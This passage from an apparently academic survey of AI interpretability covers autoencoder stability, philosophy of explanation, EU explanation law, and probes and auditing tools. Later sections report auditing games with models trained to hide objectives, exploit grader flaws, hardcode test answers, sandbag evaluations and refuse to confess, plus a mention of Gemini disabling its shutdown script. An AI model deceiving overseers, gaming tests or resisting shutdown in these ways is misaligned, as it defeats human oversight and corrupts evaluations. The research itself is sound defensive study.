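| Model | Questions where the full group changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did so |
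|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

The subsets may share one explanation, even though they look like rival ones. Suppose the model scores Scar 3 points above Simba, and each of eight neurons can reduce the gap by 1 point. Any four of them are enough to change the answer, so the eight can be split into two separate groups that each change it. Both groups work for the same reason, that each neuron reduces the gap by about a point. Real neurons in the experiment behaved somewhat like this. In a typical case, the sum of their individual effects, scaled down somewhat, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

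This would also explain why separate subsets were common when the model was unsure (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13). A bigger gap takes more neurons to close, which leaves fewer for a second group. Yavuz set the cutoff between "unsure" and "confident" after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs checking. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and it shows only what these 12 neurons can do.

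In another experiment, two tests of the same neurons seemed to contradict each other. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they had for a different capital made almost no difference, because their activity hardly varied between questions. The model apparently depends on a steady signal from these neurons that carries no detectable information about any particular city. Both results are correct, but an analyst who had only set the neurons to zero might well have wrongly concluded that they store knowledge of capitals.

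### Do different autoencoders find the same parts?

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into patterns that people can label. Whether there is only one correct set of patterns is already a question at this stage, before anyone looks for a circuit. Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the *seed*. If the patterns are the model's real parts, training with different seeds should produce mostly the same patterns.

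Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched the patterns from two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as the same if the angle between their directions was less than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity above 0.7).

Two autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 patterns. Two for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42% of about 33,000 patterns. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the patterns in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared patterns had clear, accurate labels, so a clear label is weak evidence that a pattern is one of the model's basic parts.

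Agreement also depended on the autoencoder's design and size. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2, using fewer patterns and an older design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that agreement was higher with older designs, and found that it was lower with larger autoencoders. They recommend treating the patterns as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

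*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a pattern from one had, on average, about a 75% chance of appearing in another. Most patterns appeared either in nearly all of the autoencoders or in almost none. The unstable patterns were active less often and tended to concern details such as fragments of words. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction of the model's activity or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable patterns as stable ones.

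Although the individual directions of the unstable patterns changed across seeds, together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. Similarly, one map may give positions as distances north and east, and another as distances north-east and north-west. The maps share no directions, but they describe the same places. If two autoencoders differ in this way, they cover the same region but divide it differently.

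The contrast between 30% and 75% is weaker than it looks because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model, fewer patterns and a looser rule for matching. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the patterns are the model's real parts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* distinguishes whether methods agree with each other from the harder question of whether any of them is right. All 96 autoencoders are built on the assumption that a few patterns add up to produce the activity, and they would all be misleading if that were false.

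### Asking more of an explanation

One response to conflicting explanations is to raise the standards until fewer pass, for example by favoring simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some virtues of an explanation are signs that it is true, and so are good reasons to prefer it. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Simplicity also can't decide between the rival readings of the left and right neurons, because they are equally simple.

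Better tests are a more promising way to choose between explanations. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that left out the backup heads and some others. The two matched the full model's score gap about equally well, but the cruder one did much worse when the researchers removed whole classes of heads. Both did badly when an algorithm searched for the most damaging removals, which shows the limits of this approach.

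Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to include a causal reason for ignoring any part it leaves out. They also discuss Vilas and colleagues' proposal to test explanations at several levels and against several criteria together, as neuroscientists do. An explanation that passes many different tests is more credible than one that does very well on a single measure, but more than one explanation may pass them all.

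Researchers should also check whether their method would find an explanation even where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and collects cases in which popular methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running every analysis on a randomised network too. This check rules out many false explanations, but it can't be used to choose between two that both describe the trained network well.

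Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that made causal claims about models and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to single out the claimed explanation. Two people who checked 30 papers also found none. Lin and Liu want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and describe how their conclusions would change if it failed. For example, the name mover heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit look indispensable only if one assumes that no other heads can replace them.

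### How far pluralism helps

Williams and colleagues think researchers worry too much about finding a single answer. They reject what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts, regardless of what people want to explain. They defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes.

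One example is *feature splitting*, where a small autoencoder might find one pattern for dogs and a large one might find separate patterns for poodles and terriers. Researchers often treat this as a problem because they have no principled way to decide which division is right. A pluralist doesn't need to decide, since people can use either division depending on their purpose. They can use the general pattern to stop a model from mentioning dogs, or the specific ones to learn how it tells breeds apart.

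Pluralism works well here because the two divisions are compatible. It also works for autoencoders that divide the same region along different directions, and for part of the disagreement about GPT-2's layers. The name mover heads are in the last few layers and rely on signals from earlier ones, so an analyst studying how the model detects a repeated name will look at different layers from one studying how it copies the answer.

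Pluralism does not resolve a disagreement between two analysts who both ask which layers contribute *most* to the answer and measure this in the same way. It also does not allow the left neuron to detect only "both 1" and also only "both 0". Williams and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They want researchers to judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Conflicting explanations will often predict different results for some intervention, and the pluralists' standard then gives researchers a reason to run the experiment and drop whichever explanation fails.

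Some explanations might predict the same results for every possible experiment and still describe a network differently. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Interpretability researchers could do the same, but they would first have to show that their explanations make identical predictions. The circuits in Mahale's study clearly do not, since they succeed on different sentences.

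The bank's analysts can settle their disagreement more easily, because it is about inputs that anyone can change. They can give the network the same application with a different address. If the score changes, the analyst who said the applicant's address made no difference was wrong.

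## Whether an explanation is objective or depends on its audience

Two analysts who ask the same question about a score can often settle their disagreement by running the network again. But a bank teller, a regulator and a refused applicant ask different questions, and an answer that helps one may mean nothing to another. This suggests that an explanation can only be good for a particular person. Even so, an explanation can satisfy that person and still be inaccurate, as when the applicant fully accepts the bank's letter about low income but the network had really marked her down for her address.

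Räz identifies two threats to the objectivity of explanations, which are their dependence on the audience and the falsehoods people introduce to simplify them. An explanation always depends partly on its audience, because it explains nothing if no one can understand it. The difficulty is to consider whether people understand an explanation without judging it only by whether it satisfies them.

### Why the feeling of understanding is poor evidence

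In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that both scientists and laypeople accept explanations because they feel right, and that this feeling is a bad guide to the truth. The philosopher C. S. Peirce compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout replies that alchemists surely had the same feeling, and that the ancient physician Galen must have found it very satisfying to blame melancholy on black bile.

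Trout traces much of the feeling to two biases, the first of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. The psychologists later asked the same people to recall their forecasts, and most remembered them as more accurate than they had been. After three to six months, 84% showed this bias. Explanations also come after the event, so a developer who hears that her network recognised wolves by the snow may feel she could have guessed it.

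The second bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people answered questions about common causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, rather than the roughly 99% those odds imply. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Expertise doesn't prevent overconfidence, since physicists and economists have shown the same bias in their own subjects. Trout mainly worries that people stop looking for a better explanation once they feel they understand.

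These studies tested forecasts and general knowledge, and Trout assumes that their results also hold for answers to "why" questions. Research on explanations supports him. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) describes experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, which suggest that people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things. In the best-known experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and their ratings fell after they tried to write out how the devices work.

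Anyone who explains a learned model could use the same check by asking the listener to explain it back. Trout also mentions a study in which rigorous feedback cured people's overconfidence, but he sets it aside because scientists rarely get feedback like that. People who use a learned model can get it more easily, because they can guess the model's output, compare their guess with the real output, and repeat this as often as they like.

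### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding that does not rest on a feeling. On his account, developed partly with Dennis Dieks, scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without a full calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules that speed up when heated can see, without using the ideal gas law, why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

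Intelligibility in this sense varies with the audience because it depends on people's skills and background knowledge. A chart of how the score changes with income and debt might let a loan officer, but not the applicant, predict what the network will do with the next ten applications. The chart would then be intelligible only to the officer. That difference is a fact about what the two people can do, regardless of how they feel about the chart.

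*An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, with Trout treating understanding as objective and de Regt treating it as dependent on context. But it also says that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. This agreement matters more than the dispute for someone evaluating explanations of a model, because both philosophers would have her test the recipients rather than ask whether they were satisfied.

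### Matching questions to people

Zednik tries to work out in advance which explanation each person needs. He adapts a framework that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for explaining how minds and other information-processing systems work, and assigns its questions to the people involved with a model:

| Question | Applied to the loan network | Who typically asks it |
|---|---|---|
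| What does it do? | Which risk score results from which entries? | Tellers who enter the data |
| Why does it do that? | What facts about borrowers does the score reflect? | Employees who decide, regulators, applicants, past borrowers whose data trained the network |
| How does it do it? | Through what internal steps does it turn entries into a score? | Engineers |
| Where does it happen? | Which parts of the system carry out those steps? | Engineers |

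Zednik says that people who ask why a network gave a particular output need to look at its environment rather than inside the machine. Suppose a network correctly labels an image of a handwritten 2, and a heatmap highlights pixels that together look like a 2. From the heatmap, they can tell that the network gave that label because the image shows a 2.

The same method can serve different people. For example, a heatmap could show how much each entry on a loan form affects the applicant's score. A teller who gets a suspiciously high score could use it to look for the mistake. If the date of birth affects the score much more than the surname does, a wrongly formatted date is a more likely cause than a misspelt surname. A hacker could use the same heatmap to find the entry most worth tampering with.

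Zednik argues that applicants should get answers only to "why" questions, because they own their personal data but the company owns the structures and processes that handle it. Ownership seems to be the wrong test, since the answer to an applicant's "why" question may have to refer to the network's layers, as Räz argued.

*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that matching methods to what people need to know is not enough, because social and normative values also matter and people need the means to engage critically with the explanations they receive. A loan applicant might know exactly how much her address counted and still want to argue that it should not have counted. Zednik's scheme also does not account for differences between people in the same role. An accountant and a school-leaver who ask why a bank refused them a loan may need different answers.

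### What context may decide

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made context part of the definition of explanation. On his view, an explanation answers a "why" question, and the context determines which question is being asked. Räz illustrates this with "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the speaker wants to know why *Adam* ate it, a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If she wants to know why he ate the *apple*, a good answer might be that there was also pie but Adam was on a diet. Both answers can be true, but each answers only one of the two questions.

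Van Fraassen also let the context determine what counts as a relevant answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this would let almost anything explain anything. In their example, someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than some other day, and counts only the influence of the stars as relevant. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth would then explain why he died that day. By the same reasoning, a bank could declare that only facts about income are relevant to its refusals, and its letter to the applicant would count as an explanation regardless of how the network had reached its decision.

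Räz takes a middle position in which the audience may choose the question but not which facts answer it. If the applicant asks for the smallest change that would have got her the loan, the answer depends on where the network switches from refusal to approval, which neither she nor the bank can decide.

The question still has to be precise. Suppose she earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, and the network would have approved her if she had earned $6,000 more or owed $4,000 less. The change in debt is smaller in dollars but larger as a percentage.

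| Way of measuring the change | Income | Debt | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | $6,000 | $4,000 | Debt |
| As a share of the present amount | 10% | 20% | Income |

Before anyone has chosen a measure, two honest employees could give her different answers and both be right. Once she has chosen a measure, perhaps because she can pay off debt but can't get a pay rise, only one answer is right. Beisbart and Räz claim more generally that people care about different aspects of a model and weigh them differently, but that whether an explanation has properly dealt with a particular aspect is "a matter of objective fact".

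This is convincing for the truth of an answer. But whether an answer addresses the question *properly* also depends on whether the person who asked can understand it, and on this point Räz's solution suits scientists better than applicants. He says that in science the community decides by consensus what people can grasp, so the standard does not depend on individuals, although the community can be wrong. A refused applicant does not belong to that community and has no time to train for it.

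The bank could give her a simplified version, but Räz argues that this may mislead her unless the bank also explains how that version departs from the full account. That explanation may overload her with the details the bank had meant to spare her. He suggests giving people the simplified version together with an expert who can tell them which differences matter for their purposes. This would probably work, but it costs far more than sending everyone the same letter.

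### Testing explanations on people

Whether a particular group of people can use an explanation is a factual question, and experiments on it have produced some surprising results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether using fewer input variables and showing the calculation make a model easier to understand, as people commonly think.

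They ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in New York using a simple additive model. The model used two input variables for some participants and eight for others. Some participants could see how much each variable added to the price, while others saw only the result. The models behaved almost identically, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the models. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

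| What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | People who could see the two-variable model did best |
| Following the model's prediction | No sign that people followed the visible two-variable model more closely |
| Correcting the model's large mistakes | People who could see the calculation did worse |

People who saw the model's calculation were less likely to correct its large overestimates for unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. This last result is surprising because the calculation showed how much the model added for each bathroom, which should have made the cause of the mistake obvious. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In a later experiment, they found that pointing out what was unusual about an apartment helped.

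This result fits poorly with Rudin's expectation that people can see a readable model's faults, but it does not test her view directly. The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on each apartment, and she mostly has in mind developers and officials who study a model before anyone relies on it. The result does count against expecting busy people to catch a readable model's errors. The people who were best at predicting the model were not the best at noticing when it was wrong, which separates two abilities that philosophers tend to group together.

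Explanations in ordinary language can make people too trusting. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

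The study shows that people can rely too much on a model when they judge its explanations by how fluent they are, which is Trout's worry. A bank employee who reads a fluent rationale attached to a score is in much the same position as the participants. The study does not show that accurate accounts of a model's workings cause overreliance, because its explanations gave reasons to believe an answer and did not describe how the model reached it.

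*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found no reliable evidence that explanations improved how well people and AI systems performed together. An average over so many tasks can hide explanations that work well, but it gives no reason to assume that a new one will help before anyone has tested it with its intended users.

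### Teaching grandmasters what a network knows

People's capacity to understand can change. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extend it in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may have discovered ideas that human players lack.

The researchers looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept only patterns that were both new and teachable. A pattern counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of human players. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions that involved the same pattern.

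Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the patterns, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions.

Four players are too few to measure the effect precisely, and practice with this unusual style of puzzle may explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition of any pattern. If they learned something new, it was the kind of ability de Regt describes, and they might not have been able to put it into words.

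The study is still useful evidence against the fear that powerful networks rely mainly on concepts that no human could learn. It also supports Räz's decision to ask what people can grasp after training rather than at first sight. But the filter for teachability removed patterns that even another network could not learn from examples, so the study can't show how common those are. The learners had also spent most of their lives on chess, and a method that works for them is little help to someone who has only a few minutes to read a single letter from the bank.

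### Reasons that a person can contest

An applicant usually wants to know whether the bank was justified in refusing her. Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that she can often judge this from a short explanation that treats the network as if it had beliefs and aims, provided the explanation also predicts what the network will do in other cases. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people predict a chess computer's moves most easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli does not claim that networks literally have beliefs.

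Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could publish brain scans taken as its members voted, but residents would learn much more from the two or three reasons that persuaded the majority. Nobody demands scans from human officials, whose brains are at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Zerilli therefore sees no general reason to demand more from a network that does an official's job.

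The example of the wolves and huskies shows that a person may need little detail from an explanation. The explanation amounts to "there is snow in the picture, so this is a wolf", and anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject that reasoning without knowing anything about the network's layers. Likewise, if a parole tool gave a prisoner a high risk score because of his Hispanic heritage, he would need to know only that to challenge the decision in court.

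Some writers doubt that explanations of this kind are worth having. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses Scott Robbins's argument that an explanation helps only people who already know which reasons are acceptable, and that they could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write down complete rules. For example, most of us can tell whether someone drives well, though nobody could list everything that good driving requires.

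Buijsman also considers Alex London's point that medicine manages without explanations, since doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Buijsman replies that the doctors could still give a reason for prescribing it, such as that it had helped similar patients. A bank could try the same defence by telling the applicant that its network is usually right. That is a reason for using the network, but it doesn't give her any information about her own case that she could correct or dispute.

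Zerilli's account is weak because it relies on prediction to confirm that the stated reason is the real one. In his example, which resembles ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, someone explains a model's scores by race when the model actually uses age and criminal history. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. That is too generous for his own purpose, because a defendant who told a court that the model used his race would be making a false accusation. He would also miss the true one, that the model used his criminal history in a way that puts black defendants at a disadvantage. Prediction can expose the mistake only if somebody tests cases in which race and criminal history would predict different scores.

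Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to know more. One model predicted that patients with asthma were more likely than others to recover from pneumonia. The probable cause is that hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively, so a doctor who took asthma as a reason to expect recovery might send home the patients who most needed care. Even a perfect description of the network would not be enough, because it would leave out how hospitals treat these patients.

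### What European law expects

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave its clearest ruling so far on what explanation a person may demand for an automated decision. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Court had to decide whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

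The Court held that it does. The woman could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court concerned, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

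This comes close to Räz's position. The Court rejected the complete printout, which Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation, because people can't take such a thing in. The explanation must describe what the company really did with the woman's data and help her contest the decision, whether or not it satisfies her.

A bank can meet part of this standard even with an opaque network by rerunning it with a different income or debt. Stating the principles "actually applied" is easy with an additive credit model like the one Rudin's team built, but harder with a deep network, because a surrogate's formula may not be what the network applied. The bank could still report general statements it has checked, such as how strongly each input variable affects the scores of similar applicants. Whether that is enough will depend on how national courts read the ruling.

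Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can also demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision that seriously affects them is based on the output of certain high-risk systems. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The bank can easily explain the system's part by describing how its staff use the score, but explaining the main elements may not be easy. If an employee refused the applicant simply because the network gave 0.794, the score is the main element, and the bank must again explain the network.

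Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the rules about which systems count as high-risk, applicants probably can't rely on it before then. Until then they have the older right, which covers decisions that are fully automated or that closely follow an automated score. It may not cover applicants whose case an employee weighed properly, with the score as one consideration among several.

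## What an explanation allows people to predict, change and rule out

Engineers, auditors and regulators use explanations for purposes other than contesting a decision, and some of these purposes require much more from an explanation than others. For example, someone might suspect that the bank's network gives lower scores to applicants born abroad.

| Use | Example | What the explanation has to get right |
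|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | An analyst notices that birthplace affects the score | One true clue |
| Predicting behaviour | An auditor forecasts what a new applicant's score would be with a different birthplace | How the score depends on whatever differs between the cases |
| Changing behaviour from inside | An engineer suppresses the pattern that carries birthplace without spoiling the other scores | What causes the behaviour, and what else those parts do |
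| Ruling a fault out | The bank assures a regulator that a foreign birthplace never lowers a score | Every way in which the fault could arise |

A very incomplete explanation can be enough to find a fault, because people can check a clue in other ways. An analyst who spots a pattern for foreign birthplaces inside the network can change the birthplace on some applications and run them again. If the scores fall, she has found the fault, even if she understands nothing else about the network. If they don't, she has lost only a little time. But a claim that the network has no such fault covers every applicant and every part of the network, so a single overlooked part can make it false.

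Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into patterns that people can label, may be more useful for finding features than for ruling them out. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on synthetic data whose true features they already knew. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. Any features they recover may be useful clues. But if all the features were equally easy to recover, someone searching for a particular one would miss it 91% of the time, so failing to find it would be almost no evidence that it was absent. The figure for a real language model may be quite different, and nobody can measure it without knowing the model's true features.

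### Clues that lead to faults

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were collecting harmful and harmless requests to train a detector of harmful intent. One of the autoencoder patterns that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless group contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. A detector trained on this data could have learned to detect punctuation. The team corrected the data, and isn't sure it would have noticed the problem without the autoencoder, except by reading through the examples.

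This is a success, but it may not have needed an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at exposing misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool, developed at Anthropic, that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. They used it to investigate odd behaviour, including a case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

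In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at the four published cases of this kind and found that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still needs confirming, and the tool may help with that. But people often recommend such tools for generating hypotheses, and a tool is most valuable for that when it generates ones nobody would have thought of.

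### Sparse autoencoders against probes

The DeepMind team used the harmful-intent detector to test whether autoencoders were useful. It compared them with the *linear probe*, a method that takes much less compute.

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's activity. If the activity at some point in the model is a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, the probe calculates

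score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

For example, if the activity is (2, −1), the weights are 1.5 and 1, and b is −0.5, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. A positive score might mean "harmful". The researchers train the weights on examples that people have labelled, and leave the model itself unchanged.

Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts to Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they added "jailbreaks", instructions meant to trick a model into helping with a harmful request. They also disguised some harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

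A detector's *AUROC* is the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder pattern could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 patterns did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

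This is partly because autoencoders lose information. When the team trained a probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, the score on unfamiliar prompts dropped by 0.048, or by 0.039 when the autoencoder had extra training on conversations. The comparison also slightly favoured the probe, because an autoencoder had helped to clean up the probe's training data.

A probe works only if somebody already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. It also explains very little, because the result shows only that information about harmful intent is present in Gemma's activity, not that this information affects how Gemma answers.

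### Auditing models with planted faults

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether others can find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a language model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered the hidden objective. The team that failed could query the model but didn't have its weights or training data. The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the network, so their success is weak evidence of what interpretability adds.

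Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. They trained four models to show each of 14 behaviours, making 56 models in all. The behaviours included constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method.

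The investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end, the investigator made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if at least one was right.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes varied openings of texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
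| Chat, and a helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a method that pushes the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change the internals helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the investigator slightly worse.

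In one case, the investigator discovered a model's hidden hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 when it was given a sparse autoencoder's patterns about regulation and criticism of governments. Two of the helper models did better, with 15 of 16.

Giving the investigator a true clue was often not enough for it to find the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found patterns related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. Pushing models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A more capable investigator might have handled both problems better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as investigators improve.

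Interpretability has done better in other auditing games. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators with natural language autoencoders did better than those using the alternatives at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. In a 2025 game about models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify them. So neither kind of tool is always better. In all these games, however, researchers had trained the fault into the model, which seems to make faults unusually easy to detect from the model's internals.

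### Predicting the effect of a change

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, they asked Google's language model Gemma 3 27B about a piece of code that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (a random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to 1 in 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the usual meanings of the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

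The researchers automated this procedure and ran it on thousands of behaviours, mostly from real conversations. They then used the results to test explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. They counted a change as altering the behaviour if it had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not altering it if the shift was at most 15 points.

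In some runs, Opus could also use a tool for reading the model's activity. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of them improved the predictions. The result was the same for two different models being predicted, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions instead of Opus. All four researchers had helped to develop at least one of these tools, so they had no obvious reason to understate the tools' usefulness.

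The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Only 0.6% of the natural language autoencoder's outputs for edits that really mattered contained an explicit statement that one caused the other. Similarly, the bank might learn from a tool that its network had represented both "born abroad" and "high risk" while scoring an application, but not whether the first had led to the second.

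This also helps explain why such tools do better with planted faults than with natural mistakes. A planted fault often appears inside a model as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas a natural mistake usually depends on something in the prompt, such as the word "max", which anyone reading the conversation can already see.

The test didn't cover attribution graphs or circuits, which are meant to supply the missing causal connections. It also didn't let predictors intervene on the model, because that would be close to running the experiment. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict by any method, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use these tools on questions that can't be settled by changing the prompt.

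### What models write about themselves

Language models can also describe why they did something, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether training could make such descriptions more reliable. They trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would have changed what they had just done. Both models improved a great deal, even on kinds of prompts not used in training.

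But they ended up about as accurate as Opus, which had only read the same conversations. In another experiment, two small models each learned from records of their own behaviour and, separately, from records of the other's. Each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The researchers found no sign that a model has private knowledge of its own workings. On this evidence, a model's description of itself deserves about as much trust as a well-informed outsider's description of it.

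Longer explanations were less reliable than yes-or-no answers. The researchers also trained models to give free-form explanations of their own behaviour, then gave these explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak models make predictions but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The researchers found many cases where the cause of a model's behaviour was hard to predict from its written reasoning, and some where the reasoning misrepresented the cause. Written reasoning is still a good source of guesses to test, as it was when Gemini disabled its shutdown script.

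### Changing behaviour from inside

According to Williams and colleagues, a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show how to change a behaviour. Researchers can test this by *steering*, which means adding a pattern to a model's activity while it generates text and checking whether the text changes as the pattern's label suggests.

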